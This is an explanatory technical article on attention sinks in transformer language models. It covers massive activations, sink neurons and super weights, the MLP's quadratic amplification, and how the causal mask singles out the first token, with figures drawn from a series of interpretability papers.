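# The circuits behind attention sinks in transformer language models, and how long repeated input disrupts them

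## How attention works and what an attention sink is

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives a large share of a language model's attention regardless of its meaning. Most large language models have one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. That token is often a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker, which carries no content. The behaviour emerges during training and is produced by a small set of components, which long runs of one repeated token can also trigger at the wrong position in the text.

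### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by looking up a vector for each token. In Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model used in much of the research, this vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Because blocks only add to the vector, a very large number that an early block writes stays there until a later block writes its negative.

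Before a block reads a hidden state $h$, a step called RMSNorm rescales it:

$$x = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} h_c^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $g$ is a learned list of scale factors, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Apart from the scaling by $g$, this step keeps the vector's direction and discards its length. If two coordinates are thousands of times larger than the rest, they almost entirely determine that direction, and the other coordinates of $x$ end up close to zero.

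An attention block contains many heads working in parallel. Each head turns every $x$ into a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how strongly one token attends to another, and values are the content that the head copies. For token $i$ and a token $j$ at or before it:

$$q_i = R_i W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = R_j W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

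The $W$ matrices are learned, $d_h$ is the size of the head, and $o_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream. The softmax, which is the fraction in the second line, makes all the attention weights $a_{ij}$ positive and makes them sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. The exponential also exaggerates differences between scores. If one token scores 5 and 100 others each score 0, the first token takes about 60% of the weight.

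The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. Every token can therefore attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. The first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, so the head's output at that position is the token's own value vector multiplied by $W_O$.

The matrices $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the rotary position encoding (RoPE). They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. RoPE does not rotate values, so it can change how much a head copies from a token but not the content it copies.

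The MLP in Llama models is a sum over thousands of neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n w_n^{\text{out}} \left[\mathrm{SiLU}(w_n^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_n^{\text{up}} \cdot x)\right]$$

A neuron has two sets of input weights, $w_n^{\text{gate}}$ and $w_n^{\text{up}}$, and one set of output weights, $w_n^{\text{out}}$. (Papers differ over which set of input weights they call the gate.) SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The number in square brackets is the neuron's activation. It is the product of two quantities, so it can become very large when $x$ lines up well with both sets of input weights. The neuron then adds its output weights, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. If a few of those output weights are also large, one neuron can write very large values into a few coordinates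 of a single token's residual stream.

### How researchers found the sink

Researchers described attention sinks before the term existed. Barbero and colleagues trace the pattern to 2019, when Vig and Belinkov described "null attention" and two other groups reported what they called a "no-op", after the computer instruction that does nothing. Those two groups studied BERT, an early Google model without a causal mask, in which attention heads favoured the separator tokens between sentences. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), these separators often received more than half of a head's attention.

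Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, where they sought to run models on texts of unlimited length. A model keeps the keys and values of past tokens in memory, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the recent ones. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping the latest 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their content. They argue that the first tokens supply much of the softmax denominator, so removing them increases all the other attention weights.

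Retaining one initial token was not quite enough on Llama-2-7B, where perplexity was 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspected that this was because documents are usually chunked in a way that leaves a more or less random token at the start of each training sample. They tested this by training small models with 160 million parameters. When every sample began with the same learnable placeholder token, retaining that one token was enough.

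Sink tokens also have unusual hidden states. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a handful of very large values among tens of thousands of ordinary ones. They loosely define a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median of its hidden state. The largest in Llama-2-7B was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. In that model, the massive activations were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly after one early layer, barely changed through the middle of the network and faded near the end. In the layers after they appeared, attention concentrated on exactly the tokens that had them.

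Sun and colleagues then set four of these massive activations to zero in Llama-2-7B. Perplexity rose to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four ordinary values did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over other texts did no harm either, leaving accuracy at 69%. The model therefore depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

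The usual way to measure a sink comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For a text of $T$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the sink score of position $k$ is

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\bar a_k^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\right], \qquad \bar a_k^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}^{(l,h)}$$

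The right-hand formula takes one head and averages the attention that position $k$ receives from itself and from every later token. The left-hand formula gives the share of heads for which that average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, usually 0.3. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines this value. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) warn in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* that the average exceeds a fixed threshold more easily in short texts, because each token divides its attention among fewer tokens. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same text length and threshold.

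With texts of 64 tokens and a threshold of 0.3, the first position scored 92% in Llama-2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. It still scored 90% in Llama-2-7B when the text was random tokens. Gu and colleagues found sinks in models as small as 14 million parameters, and in their own training runs the sink emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They also found that although the first token's hidden state has a very large norm, its keys and values have unusually small norms. Its key still draws attention because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which outweighs its small norm.

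### What the sink is for

The small value vectors fit the oldest explanation of what the sink is for. The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to add for the current token. If the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head's output is also close to zero and the residual stream barely changes. Barbero and colleagues show a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that behaves this way. It responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In their example, the BOS token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

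In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved a version of this account for a toy task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a special trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Any single layer of softmax attention that does this accurately enough must put almost all its weight on the BOS token at every position without a trigger. If some weight leaked onto ordinary tokens at those positions, the value matrix would have to map those tokens to almost nothing, but it also has to carry their content when the trigger appears. Only the BOS token can receive the weight without disturbing the output. Ran-Milo also constructed a layer that solves the task with no attention on the BOS token, by replacing the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one. The theorem covers only networks without MLPs, and for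 networks with several layers it guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. It shows that a sink can be necessary, but not that the sinks in Llama exist for this reason.

Experiments on trained language models support this. Gu and colleagues trained two models of one billion parameters, one with softmax and one with attention weights that could sum to any value. The sink score was 45% with softmax and 2.5% without it, at almost the same validation loss (3.07 and 3.10). Another method keeps softmax and adds a gate that can scale a head's output towards zero. The models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, have no attention sink when the gate depends on the current token. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) review that work in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* and report that first-token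 attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Their own models, with only about a million parameters, did not reproduce the drop. Large models such as Kimi K3 now use gates of this kind, so the sink is a feature of a very common attention design rather than of all transformers.

Barbero and colleagues propose a different benefit, at the level of the whole network. Attention averages the content of tokens, and if layer after layer does so, the tokens' hidden states drift towards one another until the model can no longer tell them apart. They call this over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down. Their argument starts from how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers:

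$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}$$

A path goes from $i$ to $j$ through one token per layer. Each $\bar a$ is the attention along one step, summed over heads and adjusted for the residual stream. $C$ bounds how strongly any layer can respond to a change. Attention to the sink reduces the weight on paths between other tokens, so changes spread less. The bound is simplified in that it treats the attention weights as fixed. Because the bound grows with depth, number of heads and text length, Barbero and colleagues infer that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks.

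They tested the second prediction by training models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of data the same. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 tokens and became common at longer lengths, although the models ended with similar losses. To test the first prediction, they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. With a strict threshold of 0.8, the sink score was 46% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% for 70 billion and 78% for 405 billion. However, Gu and colleagues had used the looser threshold on five model families and found a clear rise with size in only one, Pythia.

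A third test is easier to picture but provides weaker evidence. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further through the network when they had removed the BOS token. Some of that extra spread may come from the model malfunctioning without the token, rather than from the loss of a sink that limits the spread. In their own small models that had always seen the token at the start during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

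The two accounts are compatible, because a head that adds nothing also mixes nothing. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe the apostrophe head as an approximate no-op. The evidence for the first account is stronger, because the sink disappeared when researchers removed the need for a place to put spare attention. The effect of text length is less useful for distinguishing the accounts than it seems, since a longer text also gives an idle head more tokens that weight can leak onto.

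Neither account necessarily explains every sink. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image models. Some sink tokens had values near zero, as the no-op account predicts. Others had values of normal size and delivered the same update to many tokens at once, which could not have been discovered from the attention pattern alone. It is unclear whether language models contain many sinks of the second kind. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) argue that sinks steer certain heads towards nearby words. They also report that changes to the model's design can suppress either the sinks or the massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text.

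Whatever purpose attention sinks serve, we still need to find which heads and neurons single out the first token, enlarge its hidden state and keep attention on it. We also need to know whether they still work when the input is one token repeated many times. There is reason to doubt that they do, because on such input Gu and colleagues measured a first-position sink score of 62% in GPT2-XL, an older model from OpenAI, but exactly 0 in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) connect the sink to a known fault in which a model that should repeat a word drifts into unrelated text.

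## Finding the layer and neurons that enlarge the first token

The massive activations on the first token appear abruptly, which makes their source fairly easy to find. Researchers follow the token's hidden state through the network to the layer where it suddenly grows. They then rank that layer's MLP neurons by how much each one adds to the hidden state, and switch off the top ones to see whether the growth disappears. In Llama-2-7B, this method identifies two of the 11,008 neurons in layer 1, counting from zero. Several research groups found one of them, neuron 7890, by different methods.

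### Following the norm through the layers

The usual measure of a hidden state's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A single massive activation can dominate the norm. If all 4,096 coordinates were 0.2, the norm would be about 13. Changing one of them to 2,600 would raise the norm to about 2,600.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots the norm of the first token as it enters each layer of Llama-2-7B and the attention it receives there. On Wikipedia text, both start low and jump together around layer 2. Attention in a layer depends on the hidden states that enter it, so whatever enlarged the first token must have acted by the end of layer 1. Llama-3-8B shows the same simultaneous jump.

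Either the attention block or the MLP in layer 1 could be the source of the massive activations. To find out which, Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined each block's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations come from the MLP. Blocks in the middle of the network write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller into the same coordinates, and an MLP near the end cancels the massive activations. A layer whose MLP creates massive activations is called an amplifying layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the MLP itself a "step-up block".

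### Ranking the neurons and switching them off

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so researchers can calculate exactly what each neuron contributes. Yona and colleagues did this for the BOS token and ranked the neurons by the size of their contributions:

$$r_n = \left\|A_n\, w_n^{\text{out}}\right\| = |A_n|\,\left\|w_n^{\text{out}}\right\|$$

Here $A_n$ is the neuron's activation on the BOS token. A neuron ranks highly only if this activation is strong or its output weights are very large, and the top candidates tend to have both.

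A highly ranked neuron may not matter, since two neurons can write large values that cancel out. Yona and colleagues therefore set the candidates' activations to zero and ran the model again (zero-ablation). Their input contained long runs of repeated tokens as well as the BOS token, because the hidden states of repeated tokens can also become very large. They kept the neurons whose removal greatly reduced the norms of these hidden states, and named them sink neurons. In Llama-2-7B, the same ablation reduced the norms for both the BOS token and the repeated tokens.

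The table gives their results for four models. The last column comes from a separate line of research on model compression.

| Model | Amplifying layer | Sink neurons | Most important weight: neuron → coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | 2 | 7003 | 7003 → 3968 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1 | 7890, 10411 | 7890 → 2533 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1 | 198, 2427 | not listed |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1 | 7310, 8572 | 7310 → 2070 (base model) |

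Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight could raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. To find such a "super weight", they run the model once and look for a neuron with an extreme activation and a coordinate of the MLP's output with an extreme value. The weight that connects the two is the candidate. Apple, where most of the team worked, published an index of these weights for common models. For every model that is also in Yona and colleagues' list of sink neurons, the index includes one of the neurons they listed.

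This agreement is good evidence that the neurons are not an artifact of one ranking method. It also explains how one weight can matter so much. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight carries the activation of neuron 7890 into coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates where the 2024 study always found massive activations. Removing the weight takes away a value the model depends on.

The same neuron appears to supply the other coordinate, 1415. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified two critical weights in layer 1 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model built on Llama-2-7B. These weights connect neuron 7890 to coordinates 1415 and 2533. In Llama-3.2-1B, the paper identified one neuron in layer 1 with four such weights, each leading to a different coordinate.

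### Finding the same neuron from its weights

Li and colleagues found neuron 7890 by starting with the weights. For each neuron in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, they calculated the lengths of its two input weight vectors. A few neurons, including neuron 7890, had far longer vectors than the rest. They call these outliers "super neurons".

Input weights with a large norm make a neuron sensitive, but the norm alone doesn't determine which tokens activate it. Li and colleagues therefore measured neuron 7890's response at each position in a text. They compared the direction of each token's normalised hidden state with that of the neuron's gate weights, and multiplied the hidden state by the neuron's up weights. Only the first token scored highly on both measures, and a very large activation requires both.

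Nearly all of the neuron's output weights were close to zero, but a few were large, including the one for coordinate 2533. The neuron's activation therefore mainly affects a few coordinates of the hidden state.

Reading the weights takes little compute, and researchers can do it for every layer without choosing a test text, but it only identifies candidates. The case for neuron 7890 is strong because the weights, activations and ablation results all support it.

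### The MLP as a quadratic amplifier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how an MLP can enlarge one token so much while leaving most others alone. Using 1,024 sentences, they found that SiLU returned almost exactly its input for tokens with massive activations in the amplifying MLP of Llama-2-7B. For these tokens, they could therefore leave it out of the formula. Coordinate $k$ of the MLP's output is then approximately

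$$y_k \approx \sum_n w_{n,k}^{\text{out}}\,(w_n^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_n^{\text{up}} \cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x$$

The symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the model's weights. The input $x$ appears twice in every term, so doubling $x$ would quadruple the output.

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, that it stretches without turning. The amount of stretching is the eigenvalue. For the coordinates that hold massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one eigenvalue of $S_k$ is far larger than the others. Ignoring the others gives

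$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the large eigenvalue, or gain, and $s$ is its eigenvector, with length 1. This eigenvector is the trigger direction. The MLP produces a very large output when the input points close to it.

The final step uses the length of $x$, which RMSNorm sets to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. (The learned scale factors $g$ would change this length, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat them as part of the weights that follow.) The product $s \cdot x$ is therefore $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the trigger direction. Squaring it gives

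$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

Llama-2-7B has $d = 4096$. A token whose cosine with the trigger direction is 0.5 produces an output of $4096 \times 0.25 = 1024$ times the gain. At a cosine of 0.05, the output is $4096 \times 0.0025 = 10.24$ times the gain, or 100 times smaller. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/64, which makes the output roughly equal to the gain. A token can therefore be far from perfectly aligned and still produce about 1,000 times the output of an unrelated one.

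The formula holds only when SiLU's output is close to its input. If $x$ points away from the gate weights, the neuron stays nearly inactive, even if $\cos^2\theta$ is large.

A single neuron can create this kind of amplifier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large output weights to the affected coordinates on neurons whose gate and up weights were almost parallel. If the gate and up weights both point along $s$ and have lengths $a$ and $b$, the neuron's activation is about $ab\,(s \cdot x)^2$, and its gain for coordinate $k$ is $ab\,w_{n,k}^{\text{out}}$. Li and colleagues found that neuron 7890 has long gate and up weights and a large output weight, all of which raise the gain.

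This also explains why massive activations appear in several coordinates at once. The affected coordinates have almost the same trigger direction, so a token that enlarges one enlarges them all. The ratio between two coordinates is the ratio of their gains, which does not depend on the text. Few tokens develop massive activations because few point close enough to the trigger direction. The first token does because of how the attention blocks change it beforehand.

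Sun, Canziani and colleagues used this account to search the weights in another way, by calculating the overall size of the matrix behind $S_k$ for every coordinate and MLP in Llama-2-7B. The matrix was exceptionally large only in the MLPs that create or cancel the massive activations, and only for the affected coordinates. In Llama-3-8B, the same calculation gave exceptionally large matrices for coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062, which also held that model's massive activations.

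Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, had already linked tokens with large norms to a layer's singular directions, which are the directions that a linear approximation of the layer stretches most. The quadratic account helps explain the sharp contrast between tokens, because a linear layer would turn a tenfold difference in alignment into only a tenfold difference in output.

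Massive activations can form without a quadratic MLP. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their MLPs. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard Llama design and 3,369 with an older non-linear design. It was still 688 when each MLP was a single linear layer, and 637 when they replaced the MLPs with more attention blocks. In the last two models, the values built up gradually over several layers, so one layer would stand out less clearly in a plot of the norm.

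### A later jump in Qwen3-4B

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B is a useful comparison because it adds no BOS token, so its first token can be any word. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the jump happens later than in Llama-2-7B, at what they call layer 7 (probably layer 6 when counted from zero). They named this layer the Massive Emergence Layer, or ME Layer. It was the same for general questions, mathematics, logic problems and open-ended writing, and for inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000.

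In this layer, the first token stands out before it reaches the MLP's weights, because RMSNorm produces a longer vector when a hidden state is concentrated in coordinates with large scale factors. For example, with four coordinates and scale factors of 3, 1, 1 and 1, a vector entirely in the first coordinate comes out with a length of 6, while one spread evenly over all four comes out with a length of about 3.5.

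Shi and colleagues found this pattern in the ME Layer. Much more of the first token's squared length lay in coordinates with large scale factors than was the case for other tokens. The MLP then enlarged the difference. They measured how concentrated each token's vector was after each of the MLP's three weight matrices, using

$$C = \sum_i \left(\frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2}\right)^2$$

This measure equals 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero and $1/d$ if all $d$ coordinates are the same size. For all three matrices, the gap between the first token and the rest was greatest in the ME Layer.

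The role of RMSNorm is compatible with the quadratic account, because the two papers describe the same calculation and differ in where they separate RMSNorm from the MLP. Sun, Canziani and colleagues include the scale factors in the MLP's weights, so in their terms, a hidden state that benefits from large scale factors points closer to the trigger direction.

Shi and colleagues also removed each part of the ME Layer separately. Without the RMSNorm before the MLP, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the MLP, it appeared in the middle layers and then faded. They conclude that the MLP is the main part that generates and sustains the massive activation, while RMSNorm controls its size.

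The second result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a single layer is responsible. If a massive activation still appears after the ME Layer's MLP is removed, other parts of the network must be able to produce one. The tests are also less precise than removing individual neurons. Removing an entire RMSNorm changes the size of every input to the MLP, so this test does not isolate the effect of the scale factors.

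### Where the search can mislead

A large norm or a large write suggests that a component matters, but an ablation is needed to confirm it. Su and colleagues studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Three experts in early layers and three in the last layer all wrote unusually large values. Removing the early ones raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, whereas removing the late ones raised it only to 8.71. The early experts create the massive activations that later layers use, but the late ones act after those layers have finished.

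A large norm is also not enough to make a token a sink. Li and colleagues multiplied the attention output of one ordinary token in Llama-2-7B by a constant, which lengthened it without changing its direction, and no sink formed. When they enlarged only the difference between this output and the average output, the token became a sink. This fits the quadratic account, in which the amplifier responds to a particular direction.

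Not every model needs massive activations to have sinks. In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, an extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink only fell from 46% to 45%. If an ablation shrinks the norm, attention therefore still has to be measured to see whether the sink is gone. Su and colleagues did this in mixture-of-experts models and found that removing the critical experts caused the attention sinks to collapse.

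Stopping the search after finding one neuron is also risky. Yona and colleagues list two sink neurons for three of their four models, although their later repair of Llama-2-7B changes only neuron 7890. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the massive activation builds up through one expert in each of layers 1, 2 and 3, and each of these experts has a neuron with a critical weight leading to coordinate 940. Su and colleagues found that removing one expert eliminated only that expert's contribution, and the massive activation disappeared completely only when they removed all three. A researcher who tested each expert separately could easily underestimate its importance.

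Apple's index lists critical weights in layers 1, 2, 7 and 24 of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which suggests that these weights are spread out in other models too. Neurons that write to the massive-activation coordinates may also respond to tokens other than the first. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares real hidden states with predictions based on average attention. In Llama-3.2-3B, it traces a large prediction error on common function words to a few layer-1 neurons that write mainly to those coordinates.

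Papers number layers differently, which is probably the easiest problem to run into. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count each attention block and each MLP as a separate block, starting from one. Their block 4 in Llama-2-7B is therefore the MLP of layer 1 when counted from zero, and block 8 in Llama-2-13B is the MLP of layer 3. Apple's index places the super weights of both models in these layers. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) instead places the Llama-2-7B super weight in the "first" MLP, but the coordinates it gives, 2533 and 7890, show that this is the same weight.

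Shi and colleagues seem to count whole layers from one. They place the jump in Qwen3-8B at layer 7, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues place it at block 14, which is layer 6 counting from zero. Similarly, Shi and colleagues report layer 2 for Mistral-7B, and Yona and colleagues report layer 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues report layer 6 in the base model and layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version, but Yona and colleagues found the sink neurons of the closely related Llama-3-8B in layer 1. Even after adjusting for the numbering, these results differ by four or five layers. The two groups may have identified different increases in the norm. Ablating the MLP neurons in both places would show which ones produce the massive activations.

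## Finding what tells the network which token is first

Neuron 7890 in Llama-2-7B responds to the first token of a text almost regardless of what that token is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by placing every vocabulary token first in seven Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations, and the share was at least 98.4% in all seven models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, and their embeddings had barely changed from their initial random values. Tokens that developed massive activations in first position rarely did so later in a text.

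The neuron therefore needs a signal that a token is first. In models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), this signal comes from the causal mask, since RoPE writes nothing into a token's hidden state that identifies its position. GPT-2 instead adds a vector for each position, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink partly to this vector.

### How the causal mask marks the first token

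Researchers knew that the causal mask could reveal position before they connected it to attention sinks. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained language models with no position encoding. Their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 for the same design with learned position vectors. A small classifier could estimate a token's position from its hidden state in the middle layers about equally well in both models. A model without a causal mask failed to learn when they trained it without position encoding, reaching a perplexity of 147 instead of about 4. They conjectured that the mask lets a model estimate how many tokens come before each one.

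Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found a simple way for this to happen, even in a network with random weights. Such a network spreads its attention almost evenly, so the attention output for the $m$-th token is roughly an average of $m$ unrelated vectors. Averaging makes unrelated vectors partly cancel out, and the variance of each coordinate of the output shrinks in proportion to the number averaged:

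$$\mathrm{Var}(o_m) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(o_1)}{m}$$

The second token has half the variance of the first, while the 101st has only 1% less than the 100th. The first token is therefore much easier to pick out than any other. In a trained model without position encoding, Chi and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in the lowest layer, but not in higher layers. RoPE should not prevent this averaging, because it does not rotate the value vectors.

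The first token is also special in a more exact way. Its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, so the whole attention block reduces to one matrix multiplication:

$$\Delta_1 = \sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, x_1 = M x_1$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is what the block adds to the first token's residual stream, $x_1$ is the token's normalised hidden state, and the sum runs over the heads. The matrix $M$ depends only on the model's weights. For a later token, the block instead adds

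$$\Delta_i = \sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{(h)} x_j$$

which depends on the surrounding text. Since MLPs process each token separately, the first token's hidden state depends only on the token itself, at every layer. A BOS token at the start of a text therefore develops exactly the same massive activations every time.

According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this fixed map steers first tokens towards the trigger direction, the direction that the amplifying MLP enlarges most. However, the map alone cannot explain why first and later tokens differ. Suppose that $M$ gave every token the same component $c$ along the trigger direction, and that every head spread its attention evenly. A later token's output would be an average of vectors that all had the component $c$, so it would have that component too. The first token can stand out only if the heads distribute their attention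 unevenly or a later non-linear step responds to the effects of averaging.

### The coordinate that triggers the sink neurons

The signal is easier to study where it reaches the sink neurons. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens and compared the inputs to its amplifying MLP. In one example, coordinate 894 of the first token's input was 8.8, while all its other coordinates were below 2 in magnitude. For the four later tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0.

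They found a similar coordinate in all six models they examined. In some, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first token has an unusually low value there instead of a high one. In Llama-2-7B, the coordinate is 310, and it acts mainly through neurons 7890 and 10411, the same two that Yona and colleagues had identified by ablation. In a DeepSeek model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the coordinate acts through neurons 198 and 2427 in layer 1, the pair that Yona and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. This makes layer 1 a more likely amplifying layer for that family than the later layer Shi and colleagues reported.

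To test whether coordinate 894 can trigger massive activations, Mao and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B's amplifying MLP random vectors that contained a few very large values. The output had massive activations when the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742.

They also overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token in ten ordinary sentences and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. This differs from the usual sink score, which counts heads above a threshold. The share was normally 89%, and it fell to about 46% when they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower. The first token would receive part of that 46% even without a sink, because every later token can attend to it. In a ten-token sentence, perfectly even attention would give it 29%.

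The same experiment shows that the coordinate is only part of the signal. The share stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5, a range that includes the values of ordinary later tokens, so removing the unusually high value did not remove the sink. Other coordinates of the first token must also help activate the neuron, and a strongly negative value in coordinate 894 probably overrides them by closing the neuron's gate.

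### Three descriptions of the signal

Three groups agree that the causal mask makes the first token's attention output unusual, because that output contains nothing from other tokens. They differ over which feature of the output marks the token as first.

Yona and colleagues emphasise particular heads in the first layer of Llama-2-7B, which they call "other token detectors". In these heads, a token's query and its own key are nearly perpendicular, so the heads tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The mask leaves the first token no other token to attend to, so it attends to itself.

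This preference makes the first token stand out more than uniform attention would. The first token's output always comes entirely from its own value. If the second token attended equally to itself and the first token, half of its output would come from its own value. If its attention score for the first token were 3 higher than its score for itself, that share would fall to about 5%.

Yona and colleagues found that, for many tokens, the output of a single first-layer head was enough to mark the token as first, but the head differed from token to token. Head 4 covers many word beginnings, such as "Sch" and "Com", while head 30 covers words such as "elements" and "description". This division between heads could produce the uneven attention that the fixed map requires. If head 4 writes the mark only when it copies a token from its own group, and later tokens in that group mostly attend to tokens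 outside the group, the mark will appear mainly on first tokens.

Kiya and colleagues offer a more general description, which they call "value-non-mixing". A token is in this state when every value vector it attends to is identical to its own. Its attention output is then its own value multiplied by $W_O$, as if it had attended only to itself. The first token is always in this state. A later token can be in it if an experimenter forces the token to attend only to itself, or if all the tokens before it are identical to it.

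This definition is all or nothing. Softmax gives every visible token a nonzero weight, so on ordinary text even slight mixing of different values fails the definition. Kiya and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a sink's strength would require a graded measure of mixing, which they leave for future work.

For Li and colleagues, the important feature is variance. They gave Llama-2-7B many sequences of random tokens and measured how much each coordinate of the attention output in layer 1 varied from one sequence to another. The variation was much greater at the first position and dropped sharply after it. The output matrix $W_O$ preserved this gap, partly because it tends to give more weight to the coordinates in which the first token varies most. (The average rank correlation was 0.32.)

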